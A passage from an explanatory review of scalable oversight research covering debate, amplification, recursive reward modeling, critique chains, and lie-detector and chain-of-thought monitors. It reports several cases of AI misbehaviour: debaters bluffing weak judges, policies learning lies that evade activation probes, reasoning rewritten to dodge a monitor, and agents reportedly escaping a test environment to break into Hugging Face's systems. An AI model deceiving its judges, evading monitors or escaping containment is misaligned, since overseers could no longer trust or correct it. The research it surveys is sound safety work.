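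Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent study that trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, in a similar game with a weaker judge. Accuracy rose during training, but the judge got worse, rejecting more and more right answers as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the starting point. The other team's policy could already solve most of its easier problems, and they think this is why that team limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens, artificially weakening it.

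Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training compares each answer with the others to the same question. If the judge approves one right answer in five and one wrong answer in fifty, it rejects most answers, but right answers still score above average and become more common. The concurrent study reported only one run of each kind, so its numbers could change. Still, it suggests that a judge's verdicts can work as a training reward even when they provide very little evidence about whether a particular answer, such as a company's finished report, is right.

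### Whether the critic needs to learn

In the theory of debate, two debaters improve against each other. This matters for safety, but it also makes training slower and harder to keep stable. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic gave no better results than no critic, and concluded that Alice and the critic must be trained together.

Arcadia Alignment, a group doing empirical research on debate, reached a different result with a method that takes less compute than training. Its researchers used best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several attempts. For each of 28 problems in coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. The researchers could then choose solutions that the judge rated highly and criticisms that most lowered its rating of a solution, and vary how strongly they optimised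 each side.

With solutions chosen by the judge's score alone, accuracy on the coding problems fell as the solutions won more often. Adding a criticism from an untrained critic prevented this drop. Choosing the most damaging of ten criticisms, instead of a random one, made almost no further difference to accuracy.

The two findings may be compatible. Picking the best of ten attempts is much weaker optimisation than a full training run, and the Arcadia researchers say that a better critic might start to matter once Alice has learned to exploit the ordinary one. Best-of-n sampling also cannot show a trick spreading from one question to another, which was an important part of the failure at DeepMind. If an untrained critic is enough, much of debate's benefit would come from having somebody point out errors, and the contest between two learners would matter less than the theory suggests.

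The newer protocols have had less testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover-estimator game, using long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but in their subtitle they still describe the outcome as incentive misalignment.

### What the judge does with an objection

In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and set Bob's reward using an answer key he never saw. When they rewarded him for classifying her answers as right or wrong, he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could often tell a right answer from a wrong one but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its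 first opinion.

They also tested a much weaker judge, turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words so that it could hardly solve a problem unaided. With this judge, Bob mostly bluffed by making false claims about what Alice had written, and the judge often believed him. The verdicts were much less reliable than with the normal judge.

Letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism helped with the weakened judge but not with the normal one. The weakened judge's verdicts were most stable when Alice could reply, less stable with criticism alone, and least stable with no debate. The policy's accuracy followed the same order, and with replies it came close to the accuracy reached with the normal judge and no reply. This fits the idea that a judge who can't do the work alone depends more on what the debaters provide, although Alice's replies contained as much rhetoric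 as Bob's criticisms.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when a judge makes good use of an objection. They did no training. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and explained why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with a version of consultancy in which the strong model defended its own solution and there was no critic.

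The researchers tested five pairs of models and scored the judges by macro-F1, an average of how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done their own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
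|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs. In those pairs, it cut false acceptances, the riskier error in training, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left false rejections about the same. The third gain in the table shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

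Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to check. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true of every debater in the study. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and once a critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking of its own and instead summarised the two sides and chose between them.

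The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case in which a critic helped the judge catch a wrong solution. The programming problem was to build a tree in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The solution accepted totals that no tree can have, but the judge, working without a critic, tried the sample inputs and approved it. The critic then pointed out that a tree with three nodes must have a total of at least 5, so a total of 3 is impossible. The judge traced that case and changed its verdict.

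In the other example, a program failed when its input was 0, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. A developer reading quickly would have seen a correct objection, a table of checks and a firm verdict, and might have thought the system was working well.

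The study cannot show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the pattern. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before using debate. Anyone can look for the second by reading transcripts carefully, but measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge requires a sample of questions with known answers, which is hard to get for council reports.

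Elasky and colleagues also found that judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases with or without the replies that followed the critic's first statement. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind finding about weak judges, but those judges had been deliberately handicapped and faced debaters who were learning to exploit them. Elasky and colleagues say their result applies to judging and may not apply to training.

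Maths problems with a single final answer, which DeepMind used, can make debates hard to judge. In trial debates, Elasky and colleagues found models reaching the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic can then refute the reasoning and still be wrong about the answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. A judge who sees that a solution is flawed but must rule only on the final number may have to solve the problem from scratch, which is one of the main things debate was meant to avoid.

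### People and AI models as judges

All of these judges were AI models, though the original proposal was meant for human judges. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The human judges were 507 people recruited online, each of whom judged only one debate.

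Participants first chose the statement that seemed true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read the debate and chose again. By design, about half began with the correct general belief about the subject and half with a mistaken one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s was about early research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

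The researchers had two reasons for starting with an even split between judges who were right and judges who were wrong. If most judges already know the answer, high accuracy after a debate is weak evidence that the debate helped. Also, few judges can be corrected if most start out right, and few can be misled if most start out wrong. The even split let the researchers count both the judges whom debate corrected and those it misled.

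Accuracy among people who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. However, the debate group started ten points lower, and the percentages are consistent with groups of only about 92 and 80 people. The nine-point difference between the groups afterwards could easily be chance, so the evidence that debate improved people's judgement is stronger than the evidence that it worked better than consultancy.

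People who felt sure after reading a debate were right more often. Accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among those who reported a confidence of at least 75. A developer could therefore use confidence to set aside doubtful verdicts without an answer key. However, the debaters in this study had not been rewarded for making people feel sure, as they would be in training.

Reading the debates had mixed effects on the AI judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not a statistically significant drop, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about as good as guessing. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so the debates added little.

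The researchers also told AI judges to hold a mistaken belief. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. It is hard to know what these figures mean, because the judges were told both to stick to their assigned view and to change it if the arguments were strong enough, and people who hold mistaken beliefs are not under such conflicting instructions.

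Panels helped human judges more than AI judges. Combining people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, no way of voting produced a significant gain. When the judges were all copies of one model and had to agree, discussion cut accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of three copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, and the difference was statistically significant with seven judges.

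The study has limits that matter for oversight. The researchers wrote the statements, no specialist checked them, and the questions were unfamiliar but not complicated. The debaters argued for assigned statements and had never trained against these judges, so they had no chance to learn which falsehoods people most readily believe.

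## Amplification and recursive reward modeling: helpers trained by the judge they assist

In amplification and recursive reward modeling, the judge gets help from AI models that the judge trained earlier, rather than from an opponent that gains by exposing errors, as in debate. These assistants can take over much of the checking, but they learned what counts as a good answer largely from the judge's own verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

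### Splitting a question and learning from the pieces

Suppose a person has to advise a city on a traffic charge but can't master the whole subject. In amplification, the person asks copies of the current model smaller questions, such as how much traffic would fall, what the scheme would cost to run and which residents would pay most. The person then combines the answers, which involves value judgements such as how to weigh shorter bus journeys against losses for shops. Christiano and colleagues give the similar example of comparing two designs for a public transit system.

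Their training procedure runs four processes at once:

1. The person answers a sample of questions with help from copies of the model, and the developer records every sub-question and every answer.
2. A second model, the *human predictor*, learns from these records to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies.
3. The human predictor takes the person's place and, again with copies of the model, answers many more questions.
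4. The model trains to give the answers from step 3 directly, without splitting anything.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to copy the person's answers. The person can then use the model to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to copy those answers too. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of the model working with a person do 10% better than one copy alone, the model can still learn from their answers.

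Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five puzzles. In one, the model gets a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new place and must work out where an item ends up after, say, 40 moves. To split this question, the overseer asks where the item is after 20 moves and then where 20 more moves would take it. Amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

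These experiments couldn't show what happens when the person makes mistakes, because a hard-coded program did the person's job of splitting questions and combining answers. The program also received the correct answer whenever it asked for a basic fact. The remaining errors came from the model's imperfect learning and grew slightly with depth, because a harder question needs several of the model's answers to be right at once.

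The training moved on to harder puzzles once the model matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The amplified system had produced those answers, so this rule measured agreement with the overseer. Because the puzzles have known solutions, the researchers could also check whether the model's answers were correct. A developer training a model on the council's question could measure only its agreement with the overseer.

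### One report through two rounds

In recursive reward modeling, the helpers evaluate answers instead of supplying parts of them. Leike and colleagues describe a series of models in which the first is trained on a person's unaided feedback and each later one on feedback the person gives with help from the previous model. The helper's task has to be narrower and easier than the task it helps to judge. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, a person might use helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and track character development.

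The council's report could go through two rounds like this:

1. The developer trains a source checker. It reads one claim and the source cited for it, and writes a note on whether the source exists and supports the claim. A user rates the notes, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the checker trains on the reward model's scores.
2. The developer trains the report writer. Each report has 40 citations, more than the user has time to look up, so the user reads the checker's notes alongside the report and then rates it. A second reward model learns these ratings, and the writer trains on its scores.

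Now suppose the user always believes that the ministry studies a report cites exist. In the first round, the checker sometimes writes that it can't find one. The user assumes the study exists on paper somewhere and rates the note unhelpful, but gives good ratings to notes that confirm such studies. The checker learns to confirm them. In the second round, the writer invents a ministry study, the checker confirms it, and the user gives the report a 9. Training then makes reports with invented ministry studies more common.

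The user is now worse off than the reader who worked alone, who at least knew that nobody else had looked at the sources. The user has a written confirmation, and the log contains two approvals that look like separate evidence but come from one belief, like the research papers with a shared assumption that Bowkis and colleagues describe. In a debate, Bob would probably object to a few invented studies before he learned that objecting loses. The checker learned this before the writer's training began, so the second log may contain no objections. The notes that the user marked down are still in the first log, where an outsider with a library catalogue could find them.

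Amplification can pass on the same mistake. Early in training, the person wrongly decides, unaided, that a ministry study exists, and the model learns to give that answer. When the person later asks the model whether the study exists, the model repeats the person's own mistake, which now looks like a second opinion.

The 2018 version of amplification has some protection because its model is trained to predict the overseer's answers, so it copies mistakes but isn't rewarded for finding new ones. In recursive reward modeling, the writer gains whenever it finds something that the checker and the user both miss. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications, developers would learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximise it, which would remove amplification's protection.

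### Whether errors grow or shrink

A helper doesn't have to inherit every mistake in the user's ratings. If most ratings are right, it may learn the general rule and ignore the exceptions, as some student models do better than their teachers in weak-to-strong experiments. Leike and colleagues see an important open question in whether one model's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next or training can dampen them. They suggest using groups of models, or training models to look for mistakes and counteract them. If the growth of errors had a limit, they argue, developers could show by induction that the whole series is trustworthy, with each model's trustworthiness following from that of the one before.

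*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, likewise describes each level as relying on feedback from the level below. It adds that people would need tools for looking inside both the reward model and the agent to prevent either from behaving deceptively.

The user can also make a mistake when dividing up the evaluation. If no helper covers some aspect of the task, Leike and colleagues warn, the next model may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. Suppose helpers check the sources, arithmetic and style of a report on the traffic charge, but none checks whether the comparison city resembles this one. The writer can then always choose the city with the largest fall in traffic. Leike and colleagues propose that one model should suggest how to divide the evaluation and another should point out what is missing. They also mention judging the division by real-world outcomes, which could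 reveal an omission that neither the models nor the user had thought of, but for many reports these outcomes would arrive years later.

Leike and colleagues also recommend collecting feedback throughout training, so that a user who notices a trick can penalize it. In the ministry example, this would help only after the user had learned that some of the studies were invented, which neither the checker nor the writer would have revealed.

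### What small errors add up to

Even rare errors matter when an answer depends on many pieces. Suppose that advice on the charge needs 100 sub-answers, all of which must be right, and each has a 1% chance of containing an error that nobody notices. The chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

This resembles the obfuscated arguments in debate, which also hide one bad step among a hundred, except that here nobody has to be dishonest.

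The obvious repair is to ask several copies of the model and take a majority vote. If each of three copies is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong when all three fail or exactly two do:

$$0.1^3 + 3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 = 0.028$$

Copies of one model have the same parameters and learned from the same verdicts, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes. Suppose each of three copies is wrong on 10% of questions, and half of each copy's errors are shared by all three. Then all three are wrong together on 5% of questions, and on the other 95% each is wrong independently about 5.3% of the time. The majority is wrong on about 5.8% of questions, roughly twice as often as if all the errors were independent. Using nine copies lowers the figure only to about 5%, because voting can't remove the shared errors.

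| | One copy | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, each copy wrong 10% of the time | 10% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| At least one wrong among 100 needed sub-answers, each copy wrong 1% of the time | 63% | 3% | 40% |

The second row assumes that errors on different sub-answers are unrelated. If errors cluster, fewer reports will contain one, but those that do will contain several. An answer that can be right despite a few wrong sub-answers, like the one based on counts from 30 junctions, would also be much more reliable than these figures suggest.

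### Making amplification reliable

Christiano had already worked on this problem in 2016, when he proposed *reliability amplification*. Three copies of a model discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and all three vote on which proposals they approve of. Counting matching answers often won't work because open questions have many good answers. If each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, the three will usually give different answers. Discussion helps only if sound copies can recognise good proposals better than chance. Christiano also assumed that the copies have roughly equal abilities, since a much cleverer bad copy could tip the choice between two acceptable proposals towards the one with a flaw the others can't see.

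He hoped to alternate the two kinds of amplification. Combining many answers makes the system more capable but less reliable, and voting does the opposite. At best, voting roughly squares the error rate, so it helps more when the rate is already low. Suppose each round combines ten sub-answers, all needed, and then takes a majority of three such combined answers, with independent errors. An error rate of 1% becomes 2.6% after one round, 13% after two and 86% after three. A rate of 0.1% becomes 0.03% and then 0.003%. The method could therefore work if the first model is reliable enough.

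Shared errors change this conclusion. If half the errors are common to all three copies, voting can at best halve the error rate, while combining ten sub-answers multiplies it by almost ten. An initial rate of 0.1% rises to about 0.5% after one round and 2.7% after two, so a very reliable first model only delays the problem. Christiano expected that voting would in practice cut the error rate by a constant factor instead of squaring it. He thought it plausible, though far from certain, that this reduction would outweigh the reliability lost by combining answers.

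The proposal deals with a model that makes occasional, unpredictable errors. If a particular question fools each copy 80% of the time, the majority of three will be wrong about 90% of the time, so voting makes a wrong answer more likely. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, called *security amplification*. A judge's systematic errors belong to this second problem, because the copies learned the same wrong answer to the same kind of question.

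### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that amplification could work even with good helpers. He published his criticism with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky pictured the amplified system as a vast office whose workers each serve for one day, pass notes to one another and never see the whole task. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English produces fluent Chinese by following written rules, without understanding it. Similarly, the office could do harm even if every worker meant well, because nobody in it understands the overall plan well enough to object. In the council's case, each helper could answer its own small question honestly while the combined advice was harmful.

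Christiano agreed that a system built from well-meaning parts may not be well-meaning itself. He argued that systems become harmful through particular pressures during optimisation, so he aimed to build weak models without those pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat the process.

Another objection is that amplification could stop improving without any signal that it had. Programs that learn Go through search improve reliably because the rules decide who has won. Yudkowsky imagined a developer who starts with a network that plays slightly better the longer it runs, trains a second network to reach the same state faster, and repeats the process with no outside score. If running the network longer stops helping after some point, the second network gets no signal that its play has stopped improving. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person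 think for as long as they like, but he believed that people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face.

They seem to disagree about what kind of mistakes people make. If most human mistakes come from too little time or too narrow a view, a large team of helpers should correct them. More thought won't correct a belief like the user's about ministry studies unless the thinking leads someone to look in the catalogue.

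Yudkowsky also described what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. A program that did both would still earn a reward for solving the cube. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this, since the model would do only what the person would have done. But Yudkowsky thought that a model capable of such an imitation would already be dangerously powerful, and that a rougher imitation, good enough only to pass for human, would leave room for extra behavior that people can't detect.

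Christiano didn't expect perfect imitation either. He planned to rely on two other techniques:

- In *informed oversight*, a smarter overseer examines a weaker model's actions with some access to how the model arrived at them, for instance by sharing the model's parameters with another model that generates explanations. The overseer is smarter because it is an amplified version of an earlier model.
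- For *worst-case performance*, developers search for situations in which a model is likely to do harm, try to prove that it won't, or learn enough about its internal workings to see why it won't.

Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He had also become pessimistic about an earlier idea of training a very large group of models and removing those whose predictions proved false. Yudkowsky estimated that this would make training a million times more expensive. Christiano considered even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless, because less careful developers would get ahead.

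Informed oversight addresses the inheritance problem more directly than voting does, because it gives the overseer information beyond the finished answer. But the model giving the explanation might behave like the human simulator in the vault and diamond example, and describe only what a person would believe.

The two men also disagreed about whether people can split hard intellectual work into small pieces. Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. He asked how workers who know only arithmetic, and can learn no more than algebra in a day, could invent it without blindly carrying out steps they don't understand. Christiano saw this as a question for experiment and proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions.

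In the comments, Christiano asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, really couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. The sceptic accepted that they might, but doubted that even ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one with a week, because ten minutes is too short to learn what the others have found. Christiano replied that the knowledge could be divided too, with each person responsible for one condition that a theory must satisfy.

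If the sceptic is right, shorter tasks also make errors harder to notice. A helper with ten minutes can check a figure against its source but probably can't judge whether the figure belongs in the argument.

### How little the experiments cover

There is much less evidence on either method than on debate. Researchers have trained debaters against a fixed judge while withholding an answer key, and have tested debates on hundreds of people. In 2018, researchers tested the amplification algorithm itself on the five puzzles, but with a program in place of the fallible person. Later work has mostly studied single parts of these methods. In 2021, Wu and colleagues used decomposition to summarise whole books, and in 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied models that criticise their own answers to help human evaluators.

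*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judging a criticism is easier than judging an answer. (Xueru Wen, the lead researcher, is not the Wen who led the 2024 study of human evaluators.) A critic reads two answers to a question, explains what is wrong with them and gives its own answer. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two such criticisms, and so on.

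When 32 graduates worked through the levels of criticism on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the original answers to 83% for first-level critics, 91% for the second level and 94% for the third. In English reading it rose from 49% to 67%. Some of this gain comes from the extra work, since a third-level criticism takes about as much effort as seven separate answers. Criticism did better than a majority vote over seven answers, which reached 86% in mathematics and 57% in reading, but each test had only 64 questions. In mathematics, the third level beat a vote among second-level critics by fewer than two questions.

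Results were less consistent when people criticised the work of AI models on questions that most of the people couldn't answer alone. On harder mathematics, a large Qwen model got 63% right, and people working alone got 44%. People who read the model's answers reached 69%, and those who read its criticisms of its own answers reached 70%. Accuracy dropped to 66% at the third level, and it was lower there than at the second level in three of the four combinations of model and subject.

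Wen and colleagues also removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. This made sense for comparing levels, but it excluded the questions on which a model makes the same mistake every time, where helpers would be most likely to pass on an error.

The part of the study in which AI models criticised each other shows inheritance more directly. Wen and colleagues took questions that each model had answered correctly less than 70% of the time, and recorded how often critics reached the right answer depending on what they were shown.

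| Model and level of criticism | Right after reading two right inputs | Right after reading one right and one wrong | Right after reading two wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B, first | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma2 9B, second | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma2 9B, third | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, first | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, second | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
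| Qwen2.5 14B, third | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

When both inputs were wrong, the critics almost never recovered. Gemma's critics also became more likely at each level to repeat whatever the level below had agreed on, right or wrong. These were small models without special training as critics, and newer or larger ones may do better. Because the critics didn't learn from anyone's verdicts during the experiment, it shows errors passing up a chain of readers, not through rounds of training.

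Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how a whole chain of overseers would perform. They call this *nested scalable oversight*. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which, if it passes, becomes the trusted model for the next step. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
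- In Debate, the overseer is the judge and the debaters are the opponents.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw that the opponent has put into a program.
- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to prevent it, and a third model decides what happens.

The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess, where a difference of 400 points means that the stronger player is expected to win ten times out of eleven. Each model got separate ratings as overseer and as opponent. The researchers then fitted curves showing how both ratings depend on the model's general ability, which they measured by its score on Chatbot Arena. If $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the ratings of the overseer and the opponent at step $j$, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

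$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}$$

Suppose a game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over equally capable opponents, and both sides' ratings rise point for point with general ability. An overseer then beats an opponent 400 points more capable half the time. If it instead checks a model halfway between them, which then checks the opponent, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance that all succeed drops to 56%. Intermediate steps can therefore help, but each adds another chance to fail. When the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears to be best.

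Engels and colleagues calculated that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps for each game, the whole chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall as the gap grows. Debate's rate is the highest, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time.

The researchers multiplied the results of single games rather than running such a chain. This assumes that the steps are independent, and they note that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink. The opponents misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and no overseer was trained by the one before it.

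## Detectors that stay out of the training signal

In the example of recursive reward modeling, the source checker failed because it had learned from the same user who later relied on it. A developer can avoid this by monitoring something the judge never scores, such as the policy's internal activity while it writes a report, and by leaving the findings out of the reward. If the detector raises an alarm, a person investigates. The report earns the same reward either way, so training doesn't push the policy towards reports that avoid setting off the alarm.

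### What a detector can read

Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*, as the model reads and writes. Researchers can record these activations while the model processes statements they know to be true or false, then train a simple classifier, or *probe*, to tell the two apart. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

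Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a second model can read it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a monitor that reads this text does far better than one that sees only actions and final answers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI then extended its monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token, and automated investigators then examine its reasoning and tool use. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of running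 the monitored models.

These detectors look for signs that a model is doing something it represents as false or forbidden. If the model invents a ministry study, its activations may well show that. But a lie detector won't catch an honest mistake, such as misreading a table and writing that a traffic charge cut traffic by 40% instead of 14%, because the model doesn't represent the figure as false.

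### A lie detector that helps set the reward

Cundy and Gleave, of FAR.AI, tested what happens when a developer doesn't keep the detector out of the training signal. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up 12%. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if the earlier text directly contradicts it, so the correct label for each answer is known.

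They imagined a developer with two groups of labellers. The cheap ones prefer the lie unless something warns them, and the expensive ones always recognise it. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Expensive labellers mark 5% of the examples, and the developer trains a probe on them.
2. The probe goes through the rest, and an expensive labeller reviews anything it flags.
3. The policy trains on the resulting preferences.

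A program simulated the human labellers. It gave a reward of 2 to a lie that the probe missed, 1 to the truth, and −1 to a lie that the probe caught. It then turned these rewards into choices with some randomness, so it chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

Suppose the probe catches a share $c$ of lies and the policy lies without regard to the probe. The average reward for a lie is

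$$2(1-c) - c = 2 - 3c$$

Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for telling the truth only if the fraction of lies caught, $c$, is below one third. A probe that catches 57% of lies lowers that average to 0.29 points, so lying indiscriminately is a bad strategy. A policy can still do better than honesty if it learns which lies the probe misses.

| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Share of the trained policy's answers that were lies |
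|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

GPT-4o counted the lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. In *on-policy* training, the model writes new answers and learns from their scores, as in the method DeepSeek used. In *off-policy* training, it learns from a fixed set of answers it didn't write.

Whether the policy became honest depended on three things, one of which was the share of lies the probe caught. With on-policy training, deception jumped to more than 85% of answers when this catch rate fell below about 75%. A developer can raise the catch rate by accepting more false alarms. In these experiments, allowing ten false alarms per 1,000 honest answers instead of one raised it from about 68% to 91%.

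Another factor was how much the policy could explore. An on-policy model writes several answers to each question and learns which score well, so it can search for lies that get past the probe. The off-policy models saw only one pair of answers per question and seem to have learned little about how to fool the probe. Their deception rate rose gradually as the probe got worse but stayed under 25% at realistic catch rates.

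The remaining factor was a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the same kind that Gao and colleagues tried. On-policy training maximised

$$R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence from a fairly honest starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. When $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the probe missed. At the weakest setting, every answer followed one template, which opened with a note about responding with caution and went on to vague "initial reports". When the probe caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

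Cundy and Gleave think the policies stayed honest at that higher rate because too few lies got past the probe for the reward model to learn to reward them. If so, the protection may not last, because a more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same catch rate, and larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern. But probes also get more accurate as models grow. Cundy and Gleave don't know which effect will be stronger, and they used small models, a single dataset and simulated labellers. They also note that developers of reasoning models now use very weak penalties, which is the risky setting.

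Their probe read the activations of the original, unchanged model as it processed each answer, so the policy could evade the probe only by choosing different words. The policy also never received the probe's output directly. The probe influenced only the labels, and the policy trained on a reward model that had learned from those labels. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human labellers a "deception alarm" amounts to the same procedure. If the company that writes council reports put a warning light on the reader's screen, it would be training its policy against the light, even if unintentionally.

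Many of the lies from the 93% policy scored higher on the probe than honest answers did, but not high enough to set off the alarm. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. Someone who counted only alarms would have seen very few. For this reason, Cundy and Gleave recommend an additional monitor that isn't used for labelling, to check whether the policy has adapted to the monitor that is.

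### Keeping written reasoning away from the graders

Cundy and Gleave summarise a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning, and the reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one of these guidelines, automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. The grader scores the answer, and a separate monitor reads the reasoning.

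Companies have failed to keep detectors out of the training signal, though it sounds easy. OpenAI disclosed that in some of its training, AI graders had read transcripts that included the models' chain of thought (CoT), and their scores had affected the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

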